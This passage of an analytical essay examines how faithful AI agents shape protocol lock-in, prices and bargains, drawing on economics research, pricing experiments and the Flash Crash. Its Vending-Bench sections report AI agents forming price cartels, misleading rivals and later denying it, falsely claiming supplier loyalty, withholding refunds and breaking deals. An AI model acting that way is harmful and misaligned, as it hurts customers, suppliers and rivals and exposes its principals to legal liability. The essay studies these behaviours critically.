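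Finding out whether this happens among agents with real principals would require running the test for social maintenance on them. Anagnou and Salge suggest using logs to reconstruct a population at some moment, then replaying it with the channels for reward and punishment cut. Edge Esmeralda's organisers planned to release an anonymised record of their agents' interactions, which could make the test possible.

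## Why do shared protocols become hard to leave?

Some shared protocols last even though nobody punishes agents for leaving them. If most agents accept payment through one service, an agent that uses another has fewer trading partners, and every newcomer to the popular service widens the gap. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) models a choice between two technologies that both improve as more people adopt them. Suppose the technologies are protocols A and B, and firms of two types choose between them one at a time. Each firm chooses once, and its payoff from a protocol depends on how many firms already use it.

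| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Type R** | 10 + 0.5 per user of A | 8 + 0.5 per user of B |
| **Type S** | 8 + 0.5 per user of A | 10 + 0.5 per user of B |

At first, R firms choose A and S firms choose B. But suppose A has 12 users and B has 7 when an S firm arrives. It would get 8 + 6 = 14 from A and 10 + 3.5 = 13.5 from B, so it picks A. That increases A's lead, which gives the next S firm even more reason to choose A. Once A leads by more than four users, every later firm chooses A, and the market is locked in.

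Someone who knew all the payoffs still couldn't predict which protocol would win, because the outcome depends on the order in which the firms arrive. If each arrival is equally likely to be R or S, A's lead goes up or down by one with each arrival until one protocol is five ahead, which takes 25 arrivals on average. Each protocol starts with an even chance of winning, but if A has two users before anyone else arrives, its chance rises to 70%.

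The winning protocol becomes harder to displace as its lead grows. When A is five users ahead, a subsidy of just over half a point would persuade the next S firm to choose B, but when A is 100 users ahead, the subsidy would have to exceed 48 points. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, which presents an early version of the same model, Arthur (1983) concluded that small taxes or subsidies have no effect once the market is locked in.

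### When the losing protocol is better

In this example R firms want A to win and S firms want B, so a defender of the reduction claim could call the outcome a conflict that luck decided. Arthur also described a case where all adopters have the same preferences. Puffert reproduces the payoffs in *Path Dependence*, a survey of the research for economic historians. A is worth 10 points plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A, while B is worth 4 plus 0.3 for each earlier adopter of B. The first adopter chooses A, and so does everyone after, because B stays at 4 points while nobody has adopted it. Yet if everyone had chosen B, each adopter from the 32nd on would have been better off, and the average payoff over 100 adopters would have been about 19 points instead of about 15.

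The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that people can foresee such traps. The first 30 adopters of B would lose 93 points in total, and later ones would gain 483. A company that owned B could therefore sell it below cost at first and recover the loss from later customers. By their argument, an inferior standard lasts only if the losses from replacing it would exceed the gains, in which case keeping it isn't really a mistake.

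This remedy requires someone who knows early that B will turn out better and can profit from its success. Arthur had assumed that nobody owned either technology. Puffert replies that foresight about new products is usually poor, and that a market may lock in before anyone knows the long-run payoffs.

Foresight can also speed up lock-in. In the contest between VHS and Betamax, Cusumano and colleagues found that manufacturers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others doing so and expected it to become the standard. Arthur's 1989 paper similarly concludes that rational expectations about later adopters can make lock-in worse. AI agents that are good at predicting which protocol will win might therefore settle on one sooner, without being more likely to choose the best one.

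### Typewriters and coal wagons

The most famous supposed example is the QWERTY keyboard, whose layout kept the type bars of an 1870s typewriter from jamming. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that QWERTY won largely because typing schools happened to teach touch typing on it first. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because they could find trained typists, and people learned QWERTY because offices had the machines. On his account, this stopped people from switching to the Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s, even though experiments had shown that Dvorak was faster.

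Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. The experiments most favourable to the Dvorak keyboard were unreliable, and the ergonomic studies they preferred put Dvorak's advantage at only 2 to 6%, compared with the 35% that Arthur's 1983 paper had repeated. Puffert accepts that retraining typists wouldn't have paid, but he notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's explanation of how QWERTY won. He also cites an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient. QWERTY may therefore have won by historical accident, but the resulting harm looks small.

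Britain's coal wagons are a better example of costly lock-in. Mines owned many of the small, outdated wagons that ran on the railways until the mid-twentieth century. Scott, whose research Puffert reviews, estimates that replacing them and the associated infrastructure would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But a railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone, and regulations required it either to carry them or to compensate their owners. The mines and railways kept the wagons until the government nationalised both industries after the Second World War.

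Scott didn't examine whether the savings would have justified the cost of changing the regulations, so Liebowitz and Margolis could object even to this example. Still, the wagons show that lock-in can be expensive when ownership is divided, even if everyone involved can see the problem. Thousands of firms whose agents share a protocol are in a similar position.

### The protocols agents use in late 2026

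Agents mostly use different protocols to work with tools, communicate with other agents and make payments. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is for tools. *Explaining MCP* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a standard way for an AI application to find out which operations an outside system offers, use one of them and get a structured response. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers developed MCP at Anthropic, which released it in November 2024. In December 2025 it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation.

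*Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from over 90 million in the same month a year earlier. Downloads overstate the number of users, since automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, but use has grown quickly too. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' MCP tool calls in August were 98 times their January level. Installs are also highly concentrated, with ten of the more than 78,000 servers listed in AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* accounting for about 65% of the measured total.

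Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets AI agents hand work to each other. An agent publishes a card that lists its skills and how to contact it, and another agent reads the card and sends that agent a task. Google announced A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. In August 2026 it joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation. *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the protocol. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built support for it into their cloud services. But *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use it.

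Payment protocols look much less settled. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* reports that in April 2026 Google donated the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which it also wrote, to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for online authentication, and that Mastercard contributed a related framework called Verifiable Intent. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol covers shopping more generally, letting an agent find products, fill a cart and pay. Rijo's *Explaining UCP* (2026) reports that only 26 sites had adopted it by September. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win and advises merchants not to wait for one.

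MCP fits Arthur's model best so far, while the payment protocols may still be at the stage where a few early adopters can decide the result. MCP also provides evidence for Liebowitz and Margolis's view that rivals can coordinate, since OpenAI and Anthropic combined earlier designs into one MCP extension for interactive displays. The Agentic AI Foundation credits the protocol's neutral governance for this.

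A shared protocol can also change without losing its users. MCP's July 2026 revision was its largest since launch, and *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) explains that maintainers must now give at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature. *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* (Ghumare) reports that A2A changed so much before version 1.0 that almost everything in the 2025 guides is now wrong in its details. Firms that depend on these protocols may therefore be committed more to the people who revise them than to any particular design.

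Anyone can propose changes to MCP, and Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reports 305 member organisations, including Mozilla and the US standards agency NIST. But most of the members it names are companies, so Douglass North's warning about rules made by those with bargaining power seems relevant. A2A's supporters promise that neutral governance will prevent "platform lock-in", meaning dependence on one vendor, but a firm that is free to change vendors can still be unable to leave the protocol.

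### Identity, consent and liability

These technical standards also affect how agents identify the people they serve. A2A requires an agent to state how callers must authenticate, but version 1.0 has no dedicated place to record which person is asking. Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, an account by an engineer at the data company Eon, explains why Eon's agents need that information. Teams can define "active customer" differently, and staff may see only the data their role permits. The engineers therefore put the user's identity into a field meant for tracking conversations. This works because Eon controls the agents at both ends, but a stranger's agent wouldn't be set up to look for it there.

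With A2A, the caller sees only what the agent doing the work chooses to return, not its reasoning, memory or tools. Eon's engineers had to write an extension so that a second person could check where an answer came from. Even so, they would choose A2A again because it lets customers connect agents that Eon has never seen.

MCP now lets a company use its log-in system to control which tools its employees' agents can reach. That is reasonable in an office, but it gives employers an advantage when they and their employees want different things from an agent.

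Consent is harder to standardise. An A2A task can pause until the caller supplies more information or credentials, but the caller may be another agent, so a pause doesn't guarantee that a person has approved anything. AP2's design principles require proof of what each party intended, because a language model can misinterpret a request. The FIDO Alliance describes a newer version of AP2 in which agents can buy things with no human present, using instructions the user authorised in advance.

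Suppose Ana authorises her agent to buy running shoes for under $120, and it buys a pair that gives her blisters. AP2 can help prove that she authorised the purchase, but not that she wanted those shoes. Its stated aim is to supply evidence that helps payment networks establish accountability and liability. If the networks treat a valid authorisation as decisive, Ana bears the cost of her agent's poor judgement. Otherwise, the merchant or the agent's developer might. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, warns of unclear accountability and fragmentation. A common rule would reduce both problems, but if the rule were bad, merchants, banks and developers would have to coordinate to change it.

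### Protocols that agents write themselves

Agents could avoid some of this by agreeing on formats as they go. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro et al., 2024) proposed a system called Agora, in which two agents begin in ordinary language. If they expect to exchange the same kind of message often, they agree on a document describing its format, and each agent's language model writes code to handle it. Later messages need only the data and a reference to the document, so ordinary code can process them without the expense of running a language model. Other agents can reuse the document.

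In a demonstration with 100 agents, letting them negotiate fixed formats cost about a fifth as much as having them use ordinary language for everything. This shows that fixed formats are cheaper than conversation, but not that formats negotiated by agents are cheaper than a standard written by people. People can read the plain-text documents that describe the formats and can inspect the code. But someone would still have to find the right document and check that both agents' code follows it, which seems unlikely if agents create thousands of these documents.

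Agora doesn't remove increasing returns either. Agents still need a shared way to refer to documents, so Agora is more useful to each agent when others support it too. Agents could then become locked in to Agora itself, although they would be much freer to change the formats they use for particular tasks.

### Does a faithful agent help to close the market?

When the S firm arrived to find A with 12 users and B with 7, its agent gained half a point by choosing A. If it had chosen B, A's lead would have fallen to four, and the next S firm would have had no reason to abandon B. The faithful agent therefore helped to end B's chances, although its own principal and every later S firm would have preferred B to win. By Christiano's definition, the agent did nothing wrong unless its principal cared about those later firms or expected to choose again.

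A principal might care whether a protocol becomes hard to leave, for instance because it will need to replace its software in five years. But holding out alone would usually achieve nothing, and its agent would be right to say so. The S firms would need to act together, as they would to prevent congestion on a road.

Capable agents may weaken lock-in by translating between protocols. Suppose translation lets a firm get 90% of the usual benefit from each user of the other protocol. An S firm then switches to A only if A leads by more than 40 users instead of four, and lock-in takes about 1,700 arrivals on average instead of 25. With perfect translation, each firm could keep the protocol it prefers and the market would never lock in. Imperfect translation only delays lock-in, though perhaps long enough for people to learn which protocol is better.

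Translation between protocols probably works best for content such as product descriptions and task lists. If a message doesn't identify the person making the request, a translator can't add that information. It also can't convert a signed authorisation without invalidating the digital signature, which verifies only the exact data that was signed. The translator could sign the new version itself, but then a bank would have to trust the translator. Rules about consent and liability could therefore stay hard to leave even after message formats become easy to switch.

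## What do faithful agents do to prices and bargains?

A payment protocol can prove that Ana authorised her agent to buy running shoes for under $120, but it can't show whether they should have cost $80. That depends on how sellers compete, and many sellers now use software to set the prices that will earn them the most.

### How prices stay high without an agreement

Suppose three shops sell identical shoes, pay the same wholesale price, and face customers who always buy from the cheapest. At the price that maximizes their combined profit, they make $90 a day, or $30 each. A shop that charges a cent less gets almost the whole $90 for one day. If the other two then sell at cost forever, it earns nothing after that day. Undercutting therefore gains the shop almost $60 on the first day and loses it $30 on every later day.

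Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the shop values the future. Let δ be the value today of a dollar earned in the next period. If n shops share a total profit of π, keeping the price high pays when

$$\frac{\pi}{n} \cdot \frac{1}{1-\delta} \ge \pi, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta \ge 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

The threshold is about 0.67 for three shops and 0.875 for eight. Economists call it tacit collusion when prices stay above the competitive level in this way without an explicit agreement.

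In practice, impatience rarely stops shops from keeping prices high. For shops that can change their prices daily and face an interest rate of 5% a year, δ is about 0.9999, which satisfies the condition even for thousands of shops. Coordination is harder, because the shops have to arrive at a high price without discussing it, and each has to expect the others to punish a cut. When the condition holds, any price from cost up to the most profitable one can be an equilibrium, so the theory shows only that faithful pricing agents could keep prices high.

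### Learning programs that punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this with simple programs that learn by trial and error, a method known as Q-learning. In the main experiment, two sellers each chose from 15 prices. Each program kept a table estimating the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given the two prices in the previous round. That makes 15 × 225 = 3,375 entries. After each round, the program updated one of them:

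$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(\text{profit} + \delta \times \text{best estimate for the next round})$$

With α = 0.15, the new estimate weights the old estimate at 85% and the new evidence at 15%. The programs tried random prices often at first and then less and less. They had no information about demand, no way to communicate, and no instruction to collude.

Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0% (the competitive level) to 100% (what a monopolist owning all the sellers would earn). Profits averaged 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

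To test whether prices were high only because the programs had learned badly, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its own price by about 13% in the next round, and prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lowered the long-run profit of the program that made it. The programs also priced much more competitively when they had no memory or put little weight on the future, as one would expect if the threat of punishment was keeping prices up. Their punishments were much shorter than the permanent price war in the textbook argument.

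The researchers ran this experiment 1,000 times with identical settings. Both sellers ended up charging the same constant price in only 28% of runs. In the rest, their prices differed, moved in cycles, or both. Anagnou and Salge see the prices as norm-like, unlike the race for speed among trading firms, because sellers can punish each other and can settle on many different outcomes.

The programs' coordination was also specific to each pair. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners, average profit fell from 85% to about 20% on the same scale. It then recovered to somewhat below 85% in less than a tenth of the original learning time. The exact prices look like a convention between two programs, while the tendency to end up above the competitive level is much more general. That tendency is the best candidate here for a goal-like force, but it may not need a separate explanation,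 since every program was already trained to make a high profit.

The buyers, who paid the higher prices, had no agents and were represented only by a formula that gave the demand at each price. Agents that always found the cheapest offer might not have helped them, because sellers' profits stayed above 77% on the scale even when the products were perfect substitutes. When customers are more sensitive to price, a seller gains more by undercutting its rivals but also loses more in a price war.

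The main weakness of the experiment is that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds or more to settle, and few shops could experiment for that long. Prices did begin to rise much earlier, however.

### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations don't announce that they use it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for abrupt changes in behaviour. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, lists four behaviours: how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to the weather. The study counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks, and about 20% of stations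 qualified.

Stations that adopted the software might differ from others in ways that also affect profits, such as better management. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a given station would. Using these predictions, they estimated that adoption raised margins (the gap between retail and wholesale prices) by about 15%.

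Margins didn't rise at stations without local competitors, which suggests that the software didn't raise margins elsewhere just by forecasting demand better. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and the increase was almost 40% compared with markets where none did. After adoption, stations were also more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

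In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted pricing software. This delay fits software that has to learn that undercutting is unprofitable.

The study cannot show whether rival stations used the same software. If they did, a single supplier that collected data from several competitors could coordinate their prices, and the agents would then be less independent than they look. Clark and Ershov stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies involved.

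Drivers paid the higher margins. They had price-comparison apps, which rely on a German rule that stations must report every price change in real time. But that rule also let each station's software see its rivals' price changes as they happened. An app that finds the cheapest station is a kind of agent, but it can't save drivers much when all the stations nearby match each other's prices.

### Language models as sellers

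Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in nearly the same simulated market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the prices and its own sales for up to 100 past rounds, and could leave notes for its next turn. Its main instruction was to maximise its user's long-run profit. The prompt didn't mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was also a program.

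The researchers compared two prompts. The first repeated that the agent shouldn't undermine profitability. The second pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually means selling more, which added no information that GPT-4 lacked. Prices were above the competitive level with both, but the first prompt led to higher prices, and to profits close to a monopolist's. Both prompts look harmless, and a shopkeeper could easily choose the first without intending to raise prices across the market.

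To examine why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the agent's next price by about 0.04, on a scale where cost is 1 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about as much. The agents' notes therefore had a small effect on the prices they charged.

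The evidence that the agents punish price cuts is weaker than for Calvano and colleagues' programs. When a rival's price was a dollar lower in one round, an agent's price in the next round was on average about 10 cents lower with the first prompt and about 2 cents lower with the second. Fish and colleagues interpret this, along with the agents' written plans, as consistent with rewards and punishments. But such small reactions would do little to deter a seller from undercutting.

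When agents with the two different prompts competed, both still charged more than the competitive price, and the agent with the undercutting prompt earned more than its rival. This doesn't show that a seller would gain by switching to that prompt, which would require comparing the seller's profits under each prompt against the same rival.

The August 2026 version of the paper tests GPT-5.2 with the first prompt. The model's average price was 1.79, above the competitive price of 1.47 but below the monopoly price of 1.92. I calculate that its profit was about 43% on Calvano and colleagues' scale, lower than GPT-4's with the same prompt.

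Collusion can also hurt sellers. In a repeated auction between two bidders, Fish and colleagues told some agents that lower bids mean lower payments and others that higher bids win more often. Each bidder's profit averaged 11.5% of the item's value with the first instruction and 0.6% with the second. The auctioneer lost the difference, and used fixed rules rather than an agent that could respond.

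### What changes when sellers can talk?

In August 2026, Anthropic published a pricing game in which three to eight agents each tried to maximise their own profit. All paid the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

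Anthropic reports that agents also colluded without a private channel, matching each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board. But the post doesn't give the prices, and identical prices don't prove collusion. In the textbook version of this game, sellers with the same costs also charge identical prices when they compete as hard as possible, because they all end up selling at cost. The private-channel result is more convincing because the agents wrote down what they were doing.

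Communication doesn't always help agents cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma from the same Anthropic post, agents could talk, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their scores. As in the pricing game, they would have done better as a group by holding back. Agents that think alike may therefore abandon a plan together as easily as they agree on one.

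### Cartels in a vending business

Vending-Bench, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, gives agents more ways to make money. In the current single-player version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other.

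Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel in the Arena. Claude World, an unofficial site about the model, reports that Claude recruited all three competitors. According to Futurism, the price of bottled water rose to $3, and Claude sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so months later. It won a 40% discount from suppliers by posing as a loyal customer that bought only from them. It also saved hundreds of dollars by not paying refunds for alleged faults.

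The cartel and the withheld refunds hurt customers, who had no agents to shop or complain for them. The bad advice hurt rival sellers, whose agents could have checked it. The false claim of loyalty hurt a supplier negotiating for itself.

Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that Anthropic blamed this behaviour partly on business-specific training and training to resist hostile agents. Anderson writes that the behaviour disappeared once Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs found no deception by Opus 4.8. The model still formed price cartels, but less often than its predecessors, and it made less money.

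Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deceptive negotiating returned with Claude Fable 5. The model also proposed fixing prices in an Arena round, while its rivals, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did not. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

Agents that agree to fix prices may still break the agreement. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a July 2026 round between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in which Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than the others. It also names Opus 5 as the winner with $11,182, but that figure is the model's average in the single-player test. TechFeed gives the balances in Arena, the multiplayer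 test, as about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

An agent that breaks an agreement can hurt some people and help others. When Sol undercut its own minimum price, it deceived rival sellers but let customers buy more cheaply. An agent that always kept its deals with other sellers would have been more trustworthy to them but worse for the public.

### Is a cartel what the seller wants?

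Tacit collusion is usually compatible with faithfulness in Christiano's sense. The agent earns the profit its owner asked for, at the expense of customers, and competition law generally targets explicit agreements, not parallel pricing.

An explicit cartel is different because it could land the owner in court. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Most shopkeepers who ask for more profit don't want their agent to fix prices by email, so an agent that fixes them has probably misjudged what its principal wants or ignored part of it. Asking an agent in advance whether it would collude may not help. In October 2024, ChatGPT told Fish and colleagues that it wouldn't lead a user to collude, though GPT-4 agents had already kept prices high in their experiment.

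The Arena can't show whether its agents were unfaithful, because they have no real owner to serve. Their goal is to make money, and *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's published safety documentation, reports that the prompt in a test of Claude Mythos Preview threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. A model might treat this setup as a game in which only the final balance matters. It might behave differently for a real shopkeeper, who has a reputation and legal liability to worry about.

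Opus 4.8 was trained differently from its predecessors and behaved differently on the same kind of test, so the demand for profit can't fully explain the lying. Some of it apparently came from habits that the developer had trained into the model and no seller had chosen. But those habits may also be profitable, since the better-behaved model earned less. If so, sellers who care only about money would have a reason to prefer the less honest model.

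### When buyers have agents too

In most of these cases, only the sellers had agents, but buyers are now getting them too. Fortune reported that on 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. A Dot can make purchases through accounts that its user connects. The news outlet CNA reported in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse, a competing agent from Meta.

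An agent helps a buyer only if it chooses well. Microsoft researchers tested how well agents choose in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which customers' agents look for services and deal with agents that represent businesses. The models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so responding quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did.

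The losers are customers who could have had a better deal and businesses with good but slower offers, and all of them had agents. A customer's agent that takes the first offer may be faithful but unskilled. But if customers' agents usually do this, a business's faithful agent should reply as fast as it can, even if it needs more time to work out a good offer. Every business then has to speed up, much as Ana and Ben's assistants had to book earlier and earlier.

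Sellers can also learn to exploit such weaknesses without planning to. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso on what he calls "vertical tacit collusion", in which a shopping platform and its sellers each learn strategies that exploit biases in consumers' shopping agents. The strategies complement each other, so consumers pay more even though the platform and the sellers never agreed on anything.

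### Who gains from a stronger model?

Suppose Ben would sell his bicycle for as little as $40, and Ana would pay up to $80 for it. Any price in between leaves both better off, and together they always gain $40. How they split that gain depends mostly on their agents' skill. If equally skilled agents settle on $60, Ben and Ana each gain $20. If Ben's agent is better and gets $70, Ben gains $30 and Ana gains $10.

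In Anthropic's Project Deal, Claude agents bought and sold real belongings on behalf of the company's employees. Employees whose agents ran on Opus, a larger model, got better deals than those whose agents ran on Haiku, a smaller one. The employees with Haiku agents generally didn't notice their disadvantage, since someone who gains $10 from a trade can't see that they might have gained $20.

The person who loses out in such a market does so despite having a faithful agent. This is easier to reduce to a conflict between principals than the pricing cases are, since Ana wants a low price and Ben wants a high one. But the conflict can leave both worse off than when they started. Suppose a stronger model costs $5 per deal and moves the price $10 in its user's favor against a weaker one. If Ana and Ben both buy the stronger model, the price stays where it was and each has paid $5.

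| | Ben uses the basic model | Ben pays for the stronger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Ana uses the basic model** | 20, 20 | 10, 25 |
| **Ana pays for the stronger model** | 25, 10 | 15, 15 |

The first number in each cell is Ana's gain and the second is Ben's. Each gains $5 by upgrading, whatever the other does. Once both have upgraded, the bicycle sells for $60 again, and together they have paid $10 to the company that supplies the models. If Ana asked a faithful agent for advice, it would still have to recommend the upgrade.

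## What does automated trading show?

Financial firms were in Ana and Ben's position long before language models existed. They bought better programs and faster connections largely because their rivals did. Exchanges keep detailed records of orders, so researchers can study how automated traders with different principals affect each other. They have closely studied a crash that lasted about half an hour and a race for speed that has gone on for years.

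### Thirty-six minutes in May

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered without any news to explain the swing. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that the Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. Shares in Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent within three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. At one point, Apple shares traded for almost $100,000 each.

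The crash started in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by staff of two US regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, traced it to a mutual fund company that wanted to protect itself against a fall in the value of the shares it held. At 2:32 p.m. the company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to keep its sales at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. By 2:45:28 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and standing offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's safety system then paused trading for five seconds. After the pause prices steadied and then rose, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its earlier level.

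Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, used records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade. They classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders, which traded far more often than anyone else but held few contracts at a time. On 6 May and the three days before, these accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they couldn't absorb an order for 75,000.

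According to a 2014 draft by Kirilenko and colleagues, the fast traders bought about 3,000 contracts in the first ten minutes of the fall and then began to sell, often to each other. In 14 seconds just before the pause, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the market's volume, but their combined holdings changed by only 200 contracts.

This is dangerous when another program uses volume to decide how much to sell. High volume usually suggests plenty of buyers. But if fast traders pass the same 1,000 contracts around ten times, they add 10,000 to the volume, and the selling program sells 900 more, although no new buyer has appeared.

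### What each program was for

Several kinds of program contributed to the fall. Trading firms keep their code secret, so the instructions below, except those in the first row, are inferences from how the accounts behaved or how such orders usually work.

| Program | Instruction | Effect on 6 May |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual fund's selling program | Keep sales at 9% of recent volume, at any price | Sold 35,000 contracts while buyers were disappearing |
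| Fast traders' programs | Trade often and never hold much | Passed contracts to each other within seconds |
| Arbitrage programs | Buy the cheaper of two similar assets and sell the dearer one | Spread the fall from futures to shares |
| Customers' stop-loss orders | Sell if the price drops to a set level | Pushed some shares down further after the E-mini had begun to recover |

As far as anyone knows, these programs did what their owners had set them to do. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between the fast traders' holdings and price changes was the same during the fall as on the previous three days. In a draft, they concluded that fast traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse. In the published version, they were more cautious, writing that the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, while prices fell further.

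The selling program followed its instructions, but it wasn't faithful in Christiano's sense, because its owner wanted protection from losses and selling at any price was a poor way to get it.

### The dispute over the cause

The seller, Waddell & Reed, denied responsibility. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* quotes the firm's statement that markets normally absorb trades of this size easily and that the E-mini rallied during its trade. The rally fits the regulators' account, since the program still had 40,000 contracts to sell when prices began to rise. But it suggests that heavy selling alone wasn't enough to cause a crash.

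Figures from Kirilenko and colleagues' draft support this. Accounts that ended the day as clear net sellers sold about 84,000 more contracts than they bought during the fall, and about 110,000 more during the recovery. The main difference was in the buying, since accounts that ended the day as clear net buyers took only about 50,000 contracts during the fall but all 110,000 during the recovery.

In 2015 the US government also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, whom it accused of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. Aldrich and colleagues found that orders as far from the current price as his had almost no relationship to later price changes, so they think it highly unlikely that he caused the crash. They think a large, clumsy order was enough to cause it, because traders were already nervous. They noticed that reports of trades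 in a major S&P 500 fund arrived later and later as prices fell, and that prices recovered soon after the data feed began to label these reports as delayed. They couldn't tell whether the delay had scared buyers away or was just a result of frantic trading.

Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, emphasise the links between exchanges. Arbitrage normally lets a seller in one market reach buyers in others. According to INSEAD Knowledge, prices on different exchanges stopped matching just before the crash, and the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to crash. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive, and add that such a breakdown can be extremely costly for a large seller. If they are right, the mutual fund company was among those that lost money because of its program.

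These accounts differ mainly over why buyers disappeared, and none depends on any firm having wanted a crash. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, also concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was no single culprit.

The crash also fits the checklist for goal-like forces poorly, because similar conditions don't reliably lead to it. Aldrich and colleagues compared it with 9 August 2011, an equally tense day with even more message traffic, when prices followed a similar path but without the sudden plunge. Prices also didn't move toward any particular level. Accenture dropped to a cent while Apple soared, and in October 2014 US government bonds had a "flash rally" rather than a crash. The recovery looks more goal-like, since it brought prices back to roughly where they had started.

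### A race that nobody can afford to leave

The race for speed is much more consistent. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) traces it to the way exchanges process orders. The E-mini trades in Chicago, and SPY, a fund that follows the same index, trades near New York. When the E-mini rises, any firm still offering SPY at the old price is offering it too cheaply. That firm tries to cancel its offer, and other firms try to accept it first.

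Exchanges handle such messages one at a time in order of arrival, so even a tiny lead decides who wins. If ten equally fast firms react, the one that made the offer has a one-in-ten chance of cancelling it in time. To recover their losses from late cancellations, firms that post offers charge all investors slightly more.

A signal used to take 16 milliseconds to travel from Chicago to New York and back. A dedicated fibre-optic cable, privately built for $300 million (Romero 2015, *The Need for (Trading) Speed*), cut this to 13, and microwave links soon made the cable obsolete by cutting it to 8.5. By my calculation, light travelling in a straight line would need about 7.5 milliseconds, so the firms had nearly reached the physical limit. Trading opportunities remained, but firms had to be faster to catch them.

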